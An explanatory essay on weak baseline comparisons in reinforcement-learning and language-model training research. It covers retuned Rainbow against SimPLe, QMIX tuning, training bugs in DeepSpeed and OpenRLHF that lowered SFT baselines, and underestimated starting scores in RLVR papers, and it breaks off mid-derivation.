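Kaiser and colleagues reported that Rainbow needed at least twice as much data to match SimPLe on more than half of the 26 games, and more than ten times as much on Freeway. They described their Rainbow as highly tuned, but they had tuned it only on Pong, for its performance after a million steps, ten times the length of the test. They had also never tried more than one network update per step. Even researchers who know the problem well can run a weak comparison. George Tucker, who led the audit of action-dependent baselines, co-wrote the SimPLe paper.

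Rainbow's original settings were meant for 200 million frames, or 50 million steps, since each action lasts four frames. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides changed three of those settings.

| Setting | Original Rainbow | Retuned Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Network updates | One every four steps | One every step |
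| Steps of reward counted before the value estimate takes over | 3 | 20 |

Waiting 20,000 steps before learning takes up 0.04% of a run of 50 million steps but 20% of a run of 100,000. In the remaining 80,000 steps, the original program updates its network only 20,000 times, compared with about 12.5 million times in a full run. The retuned program makes about 98,000 updates. Infrequent updates save computation when new data is plentiful, but when data is scarce, the program can learn more by reusing its stored experience more often. The third change spreads information about rewards faster, because one update can now carry a reward back 20 steps, which would take about seven successive updates with the old setting.

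Van Hasselt and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Rainbow stores past steps and replays them during training, so its memory already acts as a kind of model that reproduces exactly what happened in the game. A learned predictor that starts from the same stored states can at best match the real outcomes, and its errors can mislead the agent. The researchers expected a predictor to be more useful for looking ahead from the current state when choosing an action, because the agent then does not learn from imagined steps as if they were real.

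The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead after 100,000, averaged over five seeds. It outscored SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. It trained on 3.2 million replayed samples, about a fifth of the number SimPLe drew from its predictor.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, counted network updates per real step. The original Rainbow makes 0.25. SimPLe, counting its predicted steps, would make 31.5 if its agent updated as often as DQN. Kielak raised Rainbow's rate to eight updates per step and shortened its random exploration period to 50,000 steps. With the 250,000-step period from Kielak's longer experiments, an agent would still choose more than half of its actions at random when the test ended.

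The retuned Rainbow and SimPLe each won 13 games. On Freeway, the retuned Rainbow scored 25, compared with 16.7 for SimPLe and 0.1 for the Rainbow in the original comparison. Kielak reported a median of 20.4% of human performance for the retuned Rainbow and 10.2% for SimPLe. The mean of the same game scores, however, favors SimPLe, 37% to 29%, because it did extremely well on a few games such as Boxing and Crazy Climber. Overall, the two methods were about even on scores, but Rainbow trained in less than a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

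Kielak found a similar pattern for episodic backward update, a method that changes how DQN replays its experience. It had beaten standard DQN on 20 of 25 games but beat a DQN with more frequent updates on only 14.

Kielak concluded that the gains came from extra updates, not from the new methods. The experiments show that extra updates, together with a few other changes, can produce similar scores, but they don't quite prove the conclusion because nobody ran SimPLe with fewer updates to see how much of its score would remain. The two methods also did well on different games, so the predictor may have helped on some of them.

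Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged both papers in a later version of their paper. They wrote that the retuned Rainbows matched SimPLe, with 13 wins each, and that van Hasselt and colleagues had used SimPLe scores from the paper's first draft, which had since improved. But they still state in the abstract that SimPLe outperforms the best model-free methods in most games.

The results removed the evidence that SimPLe's use of a predictor saves data, but they did not discredit model-based methods in general. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) credits MuZero, which plans with a learned model, with state-of-the-art results on the Atari benchmark. That fits the suggestion that models are most useful for looking ahead. Model-free methods also kept improving, and the superhuman agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* belongs to the Rainbow family. The two retuned Rainbows became standard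 comparison methods under the names DER and OTR, and Agarwal and colleagues later re-examined them.

### QMIX and its successors

In cooperative multi-agent tasks, agents share one reward, and each sees only part of the environment. The main benchmark is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each agent controls one unit in a small battle and the score is the percentage of battles won.

QMIX, a method from 2018, gives each agent $i$ its own estimate $Q_i$ of how good its actions are. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a mixing network combines these into one estimate $Q_{\text{tot}}$ for the team, under the condition

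$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

A higher value for one agent can therefore never lower the team's value. If each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate, the team gets the combination with the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$ without the agents having to communicate.

The condition also limits what QMIX can learn. Suppose two agents each choose among three actions. They earn 12 if both pick the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The first action is the best or worst choice depending on what the partner picks. The mixing network cannot represent this, so QMIX may learn actions that earn 0. Later methods, including QPLEX, WQMIX and LICA, relaxed or removed the condition, and their authors reported higher scores than QMIX on StarCraft.

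*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) found that these papers had used different code details for different methods. The published rankings also conflicted, with QPLEX beating QMIX in the paper that introduced QPLEX but losing to QMIX in another group's paper.

They first retuned QMIX alone. They replaced its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, with the more common Adam. They also used rewards from several steps in each update and lengthened the period of random exploration on one difficult map. With settings tuned for each map, QMIX's win rate rose from 0% to 100% on the map "corridor" and from 0% to 93% on "6h_vs_8z".

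They then ran the same kind of search for every method, using two maps to choose general settings. Across the difficult tasks, QMIX averaged 94.9%, QPLEX 92.5%, WQMIX 90.5% and LICA 29.2%. With five runs per method, the small differences among the first three do not establish a ranking, but the other methods no longer scored higher than QMIX.

Hu and colleagues also argued that QMIX's condition helps on such tasks. The averages alone support this only weakly. VDN, an older method with an even stricter condition, scored 91.2%, less than QPLEX. LICA's low score may be partly due to its network, which was about 76 times smaller than in its original version. Better evidence comes from two methods that work with or without the condition. Both learned more slowly when Hu and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the program the same.

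The idea behind the newer methods is still sound. QMIX still cannot represent the game with the payoff of 12, and Hu and colleagues accept that the newer methods may suit tasks where the agents' interests conflict. StarCraft battles apparently do not need the extra flexibility, so high scores there were poor evidence of its value.

### PPO with several agents

Many researchers also believed PPO needed too much data for multi-agent tasks. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, traced part of its poor reputation to settings carried over from single-agent tasks, where programs commonly split each batch of data into 32 or 64 parts and pass over it tens of times. On StarCraft, PPO did best on 22 of 23 maps when the batch was not split, and splitting it into four parts ruined performance on difficult maps. Fewer passes, usually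 five or ten, also worked better on those maps. Yu and colleagues suggest that large updates are harmful because every agent has to adapt to the changing behavior of the others.

Their PPO policy uses only what each agent can see, while the value function also receives information about the whole battle during training. With the same amount of data, this version matched or beat RODE, a newer method, on 10 of 14 maps. In a football task with three attackers against one defender, it succeeded in 88% of attempts, compared with 77% for CDS, a newer method that rewards exploration, and 8% for QMIX.

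To compare QMIX fairly with PPO, Yu and colleagues wrote their own version of QMIX and gave it an equally large hyperparameter search. Even so, it did much worse on some StarCraft maps than the version Hu and colleagues tuned in the same year. In the table, both retuned versions of QMIX trained for at most 10 million steps.

| Map | QMIX, older settings | QMIX, Hu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | PPO, Yu and colleagues |
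|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 84% | 9.4% | 88.3% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 84.4% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84% | 90% | 75.8% | 89.1% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 75% | 82.8% | 84.4% |

On 6h_vs_8z, PPO beats one QMIX program by 79 points and the other by four. These results still support PPO as a strong comparison method, but not the claim that it clearly beats QMIX on the hardest maps. Different versions of StarCraft may explain some of the gap between the two QMIX programs, and the choice of settings to search probably matters too. Yu and colleagues varied settings such as the learning rate, the network design and how often the program refreshes its learning targets. Hu and colleagues found that exploring for 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised QMIX's win rate on 6h_vs_8z by 38%, while 1,000,000 steps made training collapse. Even a search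 of equal size can leave the older method far below its best if it omits the settings that matter most for that method.

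## Mixed-policy training of language models: two bugs that lowered the comparison scores

A bug in the code that runs an older method can lower its scores even when its settings have been thoroughly tuned. In 2025, several papers on training language models reported that a new method beat the standard two-stage recipe. In April 2026, Alexis Limozin and colleagues described two bugs in software that some of these papers had used for the standard recipe but not for their own methods. With correct code, the standard recipe scored higher in mathematics than all five of the new methods they examined.

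### The standard recipe

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on worked solutions. For a question $x$ and a solution with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the program minimizes

$$-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

which makes each token of the solution more probable. In the papers discussed here, the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

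In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes its own answers, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its result matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Developers of leading models use longer versions of this sequence. According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, more SFT and a final round of reinforcement learning.

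GRPO, the usual algorithm for the second stage, typically has the model generate eight answers to each question. If all of them are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. SFT can teach solutions that the model would never find, but critics argued that it leads to rigid imitation and poor results on unfamiliar tasks. Mixed-policy methods try to get the benefits of both by using the teacher's solutions during reinforcement learning, so that the training data comes partly from the model's own policy and partly from the teacher's.

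### Five ways to mix

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed LUFFY. For each question, the model writes seven answers and a teacher, DeepSeek-R1, supplies an eighth. As in Dr. GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If the model's seven answers are all wrong and the teacher's is right, the average is 1/8, so the teacher's answer gets an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero. The model therefore imitates the teacher mainly on questions it cannot yet solve.

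In its simplest form, this method weights each token of the teacher's solution by the probability $\pi$ the model gives it, so the model learns least from the least probable tokens. Yan and colleagues replaced that weight with $0.1\,\pi/(\pi+0.1)^2$. This raises the weight of a token with probability 0.01 from 0.01 to 0.083 and lowers the weight of a token with probability 0.9 from 0.9 to 0.09.

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReLIFT, which alternates between the two kinds of training. Whenever all eight answers to a question are wrong, the program stores the question with a correct solution from the teacher. Once it has 64 of these pairs, it runs one SFT step on them and returns to reinforcement learning.

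*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines both objectives in every update and sets the balance between them based on the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Two other methods use simpler rules. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a teacher's solution and lets it write the rest. HPT uses SFT on a question if all the model's answers are wrong and GRPO otherwise.

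The next table shows published results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each number is the average percentage of correct answers over several tests.

| New method | Tests | SFT alone | SFT, then reinforcement learning | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Six in mathematics | 44.1 | 48.2 | 50.1 |
| ReLIFT | Five in mathematics, one general | 49.0 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
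| SRFT | Five in mathematics | 47.3 | 52.5 | 59.1 |

LUFFY and ReLIFT led the standard recipe by only about two points. Yan and colleagues also reported that LUFFY needed 59% of the computing time and scored 57.8 on three tests outside mathematics, compared with 44.8 for the standard recipe.

### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

A graphics processor (GPU) often cannot hold a whole training batch in memory, so the program splits the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each one, and adds the gradients up before it updates the model's parameters. To save more GPU memory, the program can keep the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory and run the optimizer on the main processor (CPU), a technique called CPU offloading. DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models, provides both techniques.

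DeepSpeed copied gradients to the CPU only for the first micro-batch and effectively dropped the rest, according to Limozin's description of the repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*.

In an invented example with one parameter, four micro-batches have gradients of −2, 6, 5 and 3. The correct average is 12/4 = 3. If only the first gradient is counted, the program computes −2/4 = −0.5, which is too small and has the wrong sign. The paper by Limozin and colleagues describes the lost gradients as those of "intermediate" micro-batches, which suggests the last one may also have counted. The result would then be (−2 + 3)/4 = 0.25, still far too small.

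Losing most of the solutions probably does more harm than shrinking the gradient, because the Adam optimizer divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Suppose a batch contains 64 solutions and eight GPUs process one solution each at a time, which makes eight micro-batches of eight solutions. If only the first micro-batch counts, 56 of the 64 solutions have no effect. In three passes through 46,000 solutions, the model would learn from about 17,000 solutions instead of 138,000, which is less than half of a single pass.

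Training still ran normally, but Limozin found that the gradient was much smaller with offloading than without it, although the two should have matched.

The bug came from an earlier fix, DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*. In 2024, the developers had noticed that the micro-batch counter ran from 1 to 4 in the first update but from 0 to 3 in later ones, so the program copied and added gradients at the wrong moments. The fix aligned the counter. A comment on the change pointed out the new bug, but it remained until Limozin repaired it in 2026. Until then, it also affected other training programs that rely on DeepSpeed, including TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, when users combined offloading with several micro-batches.

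### An average of averages

The other bug was in OpenRLHF. SFT should give every token in a batch equal weight, but OpenRLHF averaged the loss over the tokens on each GPU and then averaged those results across GPUs, so tokens had more weight on GPUs that held fewer of them.

NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* explains the same mistake with a batch of 16 tokens split into groups of 10 and 6. Each token should have a weight of 1/16. Averaging the two group averages gives each token in the larger group a weight of 1/20 and each token in the smaller group a weight of 1/12.

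If the average loss is 0.5 in the larger group and 0.9 in the smaller one, the faulty result is 0.7 and the correct one is

$$\frac{10\times0.5+6\times0.9}{16}=0.65.$$

To fix this, the GPUs first add up their token counts. With $D$ GPUs, $N$ tokens in total and a summed loss of $S_k$ on GPU $k$, each GPU uses

$$L_k=\frac{D\,S_k}{N}.$$

In the example, the two values are 0.625 and 0.675, and their average is the correct 0.65.

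This bug gives extra weight to tokens from short solutions, which is a milder distortion than the DeepSpeed bug's discarding of examples. The mistake is easy to make. justinvyu (2026) corrected it in SkyRL, a reinforcement learning library, where a micro-batch of 100 tokens could count as much as one of 900.

### Why the new methods were not affected

Yan and colleagues built LUFFY on the verl framework. According to Limozin and colleagues, they used OpenRLHF for the SFT model they compared it with. In the tests for the DeepSpeed repair, verl distributed training with PyTorch's FSDP rather than DeepSpeed and handled gradients correctly. The bugs therefore lowered SFT's scores but not LUFFY's.

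The bugs also lowered the scores of the full two-stage recipe, because its reinforcement-learning stage, even if it ran without errors, started from a model that had learned too little. They distorted the comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning as well. Yan and colleagues reported 44.1 for SFT and 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone, whereas Limozin and colleagues obtained 52.2 with correct SFT on the same six tests.

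Prefix-RFT repeated the faulty comparison by taking its SFT scores from the LUFFY paper. Ma and colleagues trained their own SFT model with LLaMA-Factory but have not released the exact configuration, so Limozin and colleagues could not confirm that the DeepSpeed bug affected it. The HPT paper does not describe its SFT setup in enough detail to check for the bug.

The LUFFY repository has included scripts for SFT and the two-stage recipe since May 30, 2025. As with the action-dependent baselines, outsiders could use the public code to trace an error that they could not have found from the paper's formulas.

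### Repairing one bug at a time

Limozin and colleagues reran SFT on Qwen with OpenRLHF, fixing the bugs separately and together. They also trained a model with verl as an independent check, a simple form of differential testing. The averages cover five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

| SFT program | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
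| Only the loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Only the optimizer bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Fixing both bugs raised the score by 5.7 points, about three times the lead that LUFFY and ReLIFT had reported over the two-stage recipe. The optimizer bug accounts for about five of those points. The repaired program closely matches verl, which is good evidence that no other large fault remains in the SFT code, since such a fault would have to have lowered both programs' scores by about the same amount.

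The two bugs explain some published scores better than others. Ma and colleagues' SFT model averaged 49.0 on the same six tests, close to the faulty program's 48.3. Yan and colleagues' model averaged only 44.4, about four points below the faulty program, so something besides the two bugs as they appeared in the rerun must also have lowered its score. The original run may have used more micro-batches per update and so lost more of its data. Differences in the test procedure could also contribute. The papers also report different MATH-500 scores for the untrained Qwen model, 43.6 in one and 65.1 in another, which is a separate problem with the scores of starting models.

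Ma and colleagues tried to tune SFT by comparing three batch sizes and two learning rates on a small dataset, and they chose the smallest batch size, 64. If the DeepSpeed bug was active, it would have biased this search. With a fixed micro-batch size, each update at batch size 256 would use no more examples than an update at 64, but the program would make only a quarter as many updates. OpenAI had warned of this danger when it advised researchers to fix bugs before tuning.

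### A low learning rate in the SRFT comparison

SRFT had the largest published lead, which Limozin and colleagues trace to a different cause. Its SFT comparison used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used, which left the model undertrained. Fu and colleagues wrote that they had tuned the settings of every comparison method, but their SFT model averaged 47.3 on five mathematics tests, compared with 57.1 for the correctly trained model from verl.

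SFT with good settings therefore closes most of the gap to SRFT's published score of 59.1 before any reinforcement learning. The low learning rate also makes the paper's comparison with the two-stage recipe unreliable, because a weak SFT stage limits the reinforcement learning stage that follows.

### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen with SFT for three passes through the data and then with reinforcement learning for 500 updates. With this full recipe, the model averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests. The best mixed-policy method, SRFT, reached 53.2.

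They also tried a much shorter second stage, with 50 updates and a learning rate five times higher. It reached 55.6, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning came early. The detailed scores for this version allow a comparison with each earlier paper on that paper's own set of tests.

| New method | Published score | Correct SFT alone | Correct SFT, then 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 52.2 | 55.6 |
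| ReLIFT | 52.6 | 53.8 | 57.3 |
| SRFT | 59.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |

Correctly implemented SFT alone beats the published scores of LUFFY and ReLIFT. The short version of the recipe beats LUFFY, ReLIFT and SRFT, though it leads SRFT by less than two points.

Limozin and colleagues estimate that the short version, which scored 55.6, takes $3.63\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, fewer than LUFFY ($6.65\times10^{19}$) or ReLIFT ($8.76\times10^{19}$). Reinforcement learning takes more computation per question because the model has to write eight answers before it can learn from them. By the same formula, the full version with 500 updates, which scored 57.0, needs about $14.5\times10^{19}$ operations, more than either LUFFY or ReLIFT.

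The difference was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that starts with weaker mathematical skills. Over five mathematics tests, the full recipe averaged 43.7 and SFT alone 33.9. The best mixed-policy method, HPT, scored 21.5.

Training rewards may explain this result. After SFT, Llama began reinforcement learning with about 60% of its answers correct, so most groups could contain both right and wrong answers to learn from. When Limozin and colleagues trained Llama with LUFFY and ReLIFT, which start without a separate SFT stage, its success rate began near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 updates. The teacher's solutions helped, but LUFFY mixes each one with seven of Llama's own answers, nearly all of which are wrong at first.

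### How far the results go

Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves with only one seed each, and on Qwen their versions scored below the published results. An imperfect reimplementation could have reversed the original bias by making these two methods look too weak. On Qwen, this does not change the outcome, because the corrected recipe also beats the published scores.

The Llama result is harder to interpret. The scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from their papers, which used a different prompt format, so the 22-point lead over HPT may not be due to the method alone. The two bugs are unlikely to explain SFT's poor Llama results in earlier work. On the four mathematics tests that both papers report, Ma and colleagues' SFT model averaged 12.4 and the corrected one averaged 38.0, whereas on Qwen the bugs had lowered the score by less than six points.

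Another possible explanation is the setup of the earlier Llama experiment. Ma and colleagues trained on only 11,000 short solutions and stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens. Their SFT model's answers to the 2024 AIME competition problems averaged 2,033 tokens, so nearly all of them must have hit the limit, most likely before reaching a result. Yan and colleagues also used only 7,300 easy questions for their main Llama comparison, because plain reinforcement learning failed on harder ones, although LUFFY's training rewards rose steadily on a harder set of 25,400 questions.

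The corrected recipe does not score highest outside mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general knowledge, it averaged 59.9 with the full second stage and 59.2 with the short one. SRFT scored 62.5, and a longer training run in the LUFFY paper scored 61.8. But Yan and colleagues had reported only 44.8 for the two-stage recipe on these tests, so most of its apparent weakness on unfamiliar tasks has disappeared.

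The bugs do not explain all of that improvement. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, SFT alone scored 24.7 in the LUFFY paper and 24.6 after correction, both about what guessing would achieve. In the corrected recipe, 50 updates of reinforcement learning raised the score to 39.6, while the two-stage model in the LUFFY paper scored 24.2.

Nobody in this comparison tried mixed-policy training on a model that had already gone through correct SFT. The five methods are meant to replace the two-stage recipe, so their developers had little reason to test this, but it is the obvious remaining use for them. LUFFY's way of learning from a teacher might still help with questions the model can't solve after SFT. The experiments also cover only mathematics training on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They remove the evidence that mixing beats the standard recipe in that setting,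 but they don't prove that mixing can never help.

### Repairs and other results at risk

DeepSpeed's developers have accepted Limozin's fix for the optimizer bug. Limozin and colleagues also submitted to OpenRLHF a fix for the averaging bug. None of the five groups is known to have replied publicly.

Limozin and colleagues list seven more methods whose SFT comparisons may need checking: UFT, CHORD, SuperRL, SASR, RED, TemplateRL and MIFO. They did not show that the bugs affected any of these comparisons. The bugs could also affect work outside this field, since researchers use the same programs for many kinds of fine-tuning.

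Developers have since found related faults in DeepSpeed. *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* repairs one that affected programs that compute several gradients before an update but configure the library for only one. With offloading, the update used only the last gradient. The repair includes an automatic test that should catch the earlier bug if it returns.

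Another report to DeepSpeed describes a fault in which the library left the last micro-batch out of the average across GPUs. The resulting error is

$$\frac{D-1}{D}\times\frac{1}{m}$$

of the gradient for each update, where $D$ is the number of GPUs and $m$ the number of micro-batches. With eight GPUs and four micro-batches, that is about 22%. Users could notice it because two runs with the same total batch size drifted apart when they split the batch differently. In a correct program, the split should make almost no difference, so changing it is a cheap way to look for the other gradient and averaging bugs as well.

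## Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning: starting models scored too low

The untrained Qwen model's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, differed by more than 20 points across the papers on mixed-policy training. Such differences matter even more in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones, because the only comparison is often the same model before training. If the test scores the untrained model too low, the reported gain is too large even when the training code is correct.

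### Answers that the test cannot read

A test program usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a LaTeX box, and counts anything else as wrong. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, often doesn't follow formatting instructions. For example, a base model that solves 65 of 100 problems but boxes only three quarters of its answers would score about 49. Because unboxed answers receive no reward, reinforcement learning would soon train the model to use the box, raising its score by 16 points to 65 without teaching it any mathematics.

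Other settings can lower the starting score. A base model may do badly with the wording of the prompt or with the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token. A length limit can cut an answer off before the model reaches a result.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, reviewed seven widely discussed RLVR papers. One used random rewards, one trained on a single example, and three rewarded models for their own confidence. Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' starting scores with official figures from Qwen's developers or with the standardized tests of Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores, so the true size of their gains was unclear. In several cases, the trained model scored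 lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

Chandak and colleagues suspected that prompts, answer parsing, temperature and output limits caused the low starting scores, but they often had to guess because the papers described their tests incompletely. Some of the official scores came from prompts that included a few worked examples, which the trained models did not get. Chandak and colleagues conceded that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argued that a method for improving reasoning should still raise scores more than a few worked examples do.

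The paper on single-example training reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0 to 73.6 on MATH-500, according to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the review by Baobao Algorithm Notes. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7 for the same model before that training. From that starting score, the gain would be about 22 points instead of 38.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes two more distortions. Researchers may test the trained and untrained models with different computing budgets, and training may turn a model's abstentions into confident answers. Guessing can only raise the score on a test that gives no credit for abstaining.

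### A 21-point gain from random rewards

The most surprising of the seven papers was *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the usual reward with increasingly uninformative ones. The majority-vote reward went to answers that matched the model's most common answer before this training. The incorrect reward went only to answers that matched a particular wrong one. The format reward went to any response with a non-empty answer box, and the random reward was given by coin flip.

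The untrained model scored 49.4 on MATH-500 in their test and 64.3 when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it. The table shows how the gains change with the higher score.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
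| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Random rewards produce almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards when measured against the lower starting score, but less than half when measured against the higher one. Against the higher score, the format reward produces no gain.

Shao and colleagues themselves found that the untrained model's score depends heavily on the prompt. They tried five prompts, including one of Latin placeholder text.

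| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Answers the program could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' | 61.6 | 93.1% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1% |

With the placeholder text, the untrained model scored within two points of the model trained on random rewards. Unreadable answers explain only part of the spread in scores across prompts. The "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default prompt but a higher score, so the prompt must also affect how the model solves the problems.

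### Would the trained model score higher too?

In an online discussion of the review, a reader objected that Chandak and colleagues had not re-scored the trained models. The last column of the table of rewards has the same weakness, because it compares scores measured under different test setups. If the better setup adds 15 points to every model's score, the trained model would score about 86 and the gain would still be 21 points. If it raises only the untrained model's score, the gain would fall to about 6 points.

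The reviewers agreed that all the models should be tested the same way, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They also cited two other papers that reported a score of about 64 for the untrained model. Their main point, they wrote, was that if different test settings alone can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether the training improves reasoning. The reader concluded that the seven papers had insufficient evidence for their claims, which is a weaker criticism than saying the claims were wrong.

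Shao and colleagues partly answered this question by repeating the training with each of the five prompts, using the same prompt for training and testing. With three of the prompts (Qwen's default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo's), the models started at scores from 49.4 to 63.2 but ended at similar scores. A better prompt therefore raised the starting score much more than the final score, which made the gain from training smaller.

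*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Using the template greatly lowered the base model's score, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it got without the template.

Neither experiment re-scores the original trained models. This is now possible because the Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, links to them.

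### Which gains survived re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues studied a different set of methods and did test models under the same conditions before and after training. The original papers used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and from one to 64 attempts per question.

Two popular tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME or 2.5 on AMC. When the same finished model was tested 20 times, its scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. This variation comes only from how the model samples its answers, and differences between training runs add to it. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard deviation of its score on a single test is 8.4 points. With 500 problems, it is about 2.

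Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. One model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters with different hardware. Two test programs gave one model the same score, 26.6, but a second model scored 22.2 on one program and 17.7 on the other.

For the re-evaluation, the researchers tuned the sampling settings for each model, used suitable prompts, and averaged ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The table shows some of the results. R1-Distill is a small Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

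| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B, before RLVR** | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 85.1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| FastCuRL | 87.9 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RLVR** | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, before RLVR** | 64.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
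| SimpleRL-Zoo | 77.9 | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 83.9 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

Open-RS reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the methods that started from R1-Distill, they considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust. All the methods that started from the two 7-billion-parameter base models still gained 12 to 19 points on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore go too far when they write, in the caption to their main results, that reinforcement learning brings no meaningful gains.

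Hochlehnert and colleagues also note that Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 82.9 on MATH-500, higher than any of the three RLVR versions. They take this as evidence that instruction tuning works better. But according to Shao and colleagues, the instruction-tuned model was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

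LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 10 and 7 points on AIME 2024 but, as the last column of the table shows, hardly changed on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting to the older tests. The AIME 2025 problems also could not have been in the Qwen2.5 models' pretraining data, because they appeared after the models were released.

### How a coin flip can change a model

A better starting score shrinks the gain from random rewards but does not explain the rest of it. In theory, there should be none. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the average advantage is zero. With random rewards, the advantage is also independent of the answer, and without clipping the expected gradient is

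$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=0.$$

Even if most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, that doesn't explain why random rewards help, because most of the penalized answers are then correct too and the effects cancel.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that clipping upsets this balance. While the probability ratio $\rho$ stays between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, positive and negative random advantages cancel. Above that range, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below it, only the upward pushes remain. The expected gradient becomes

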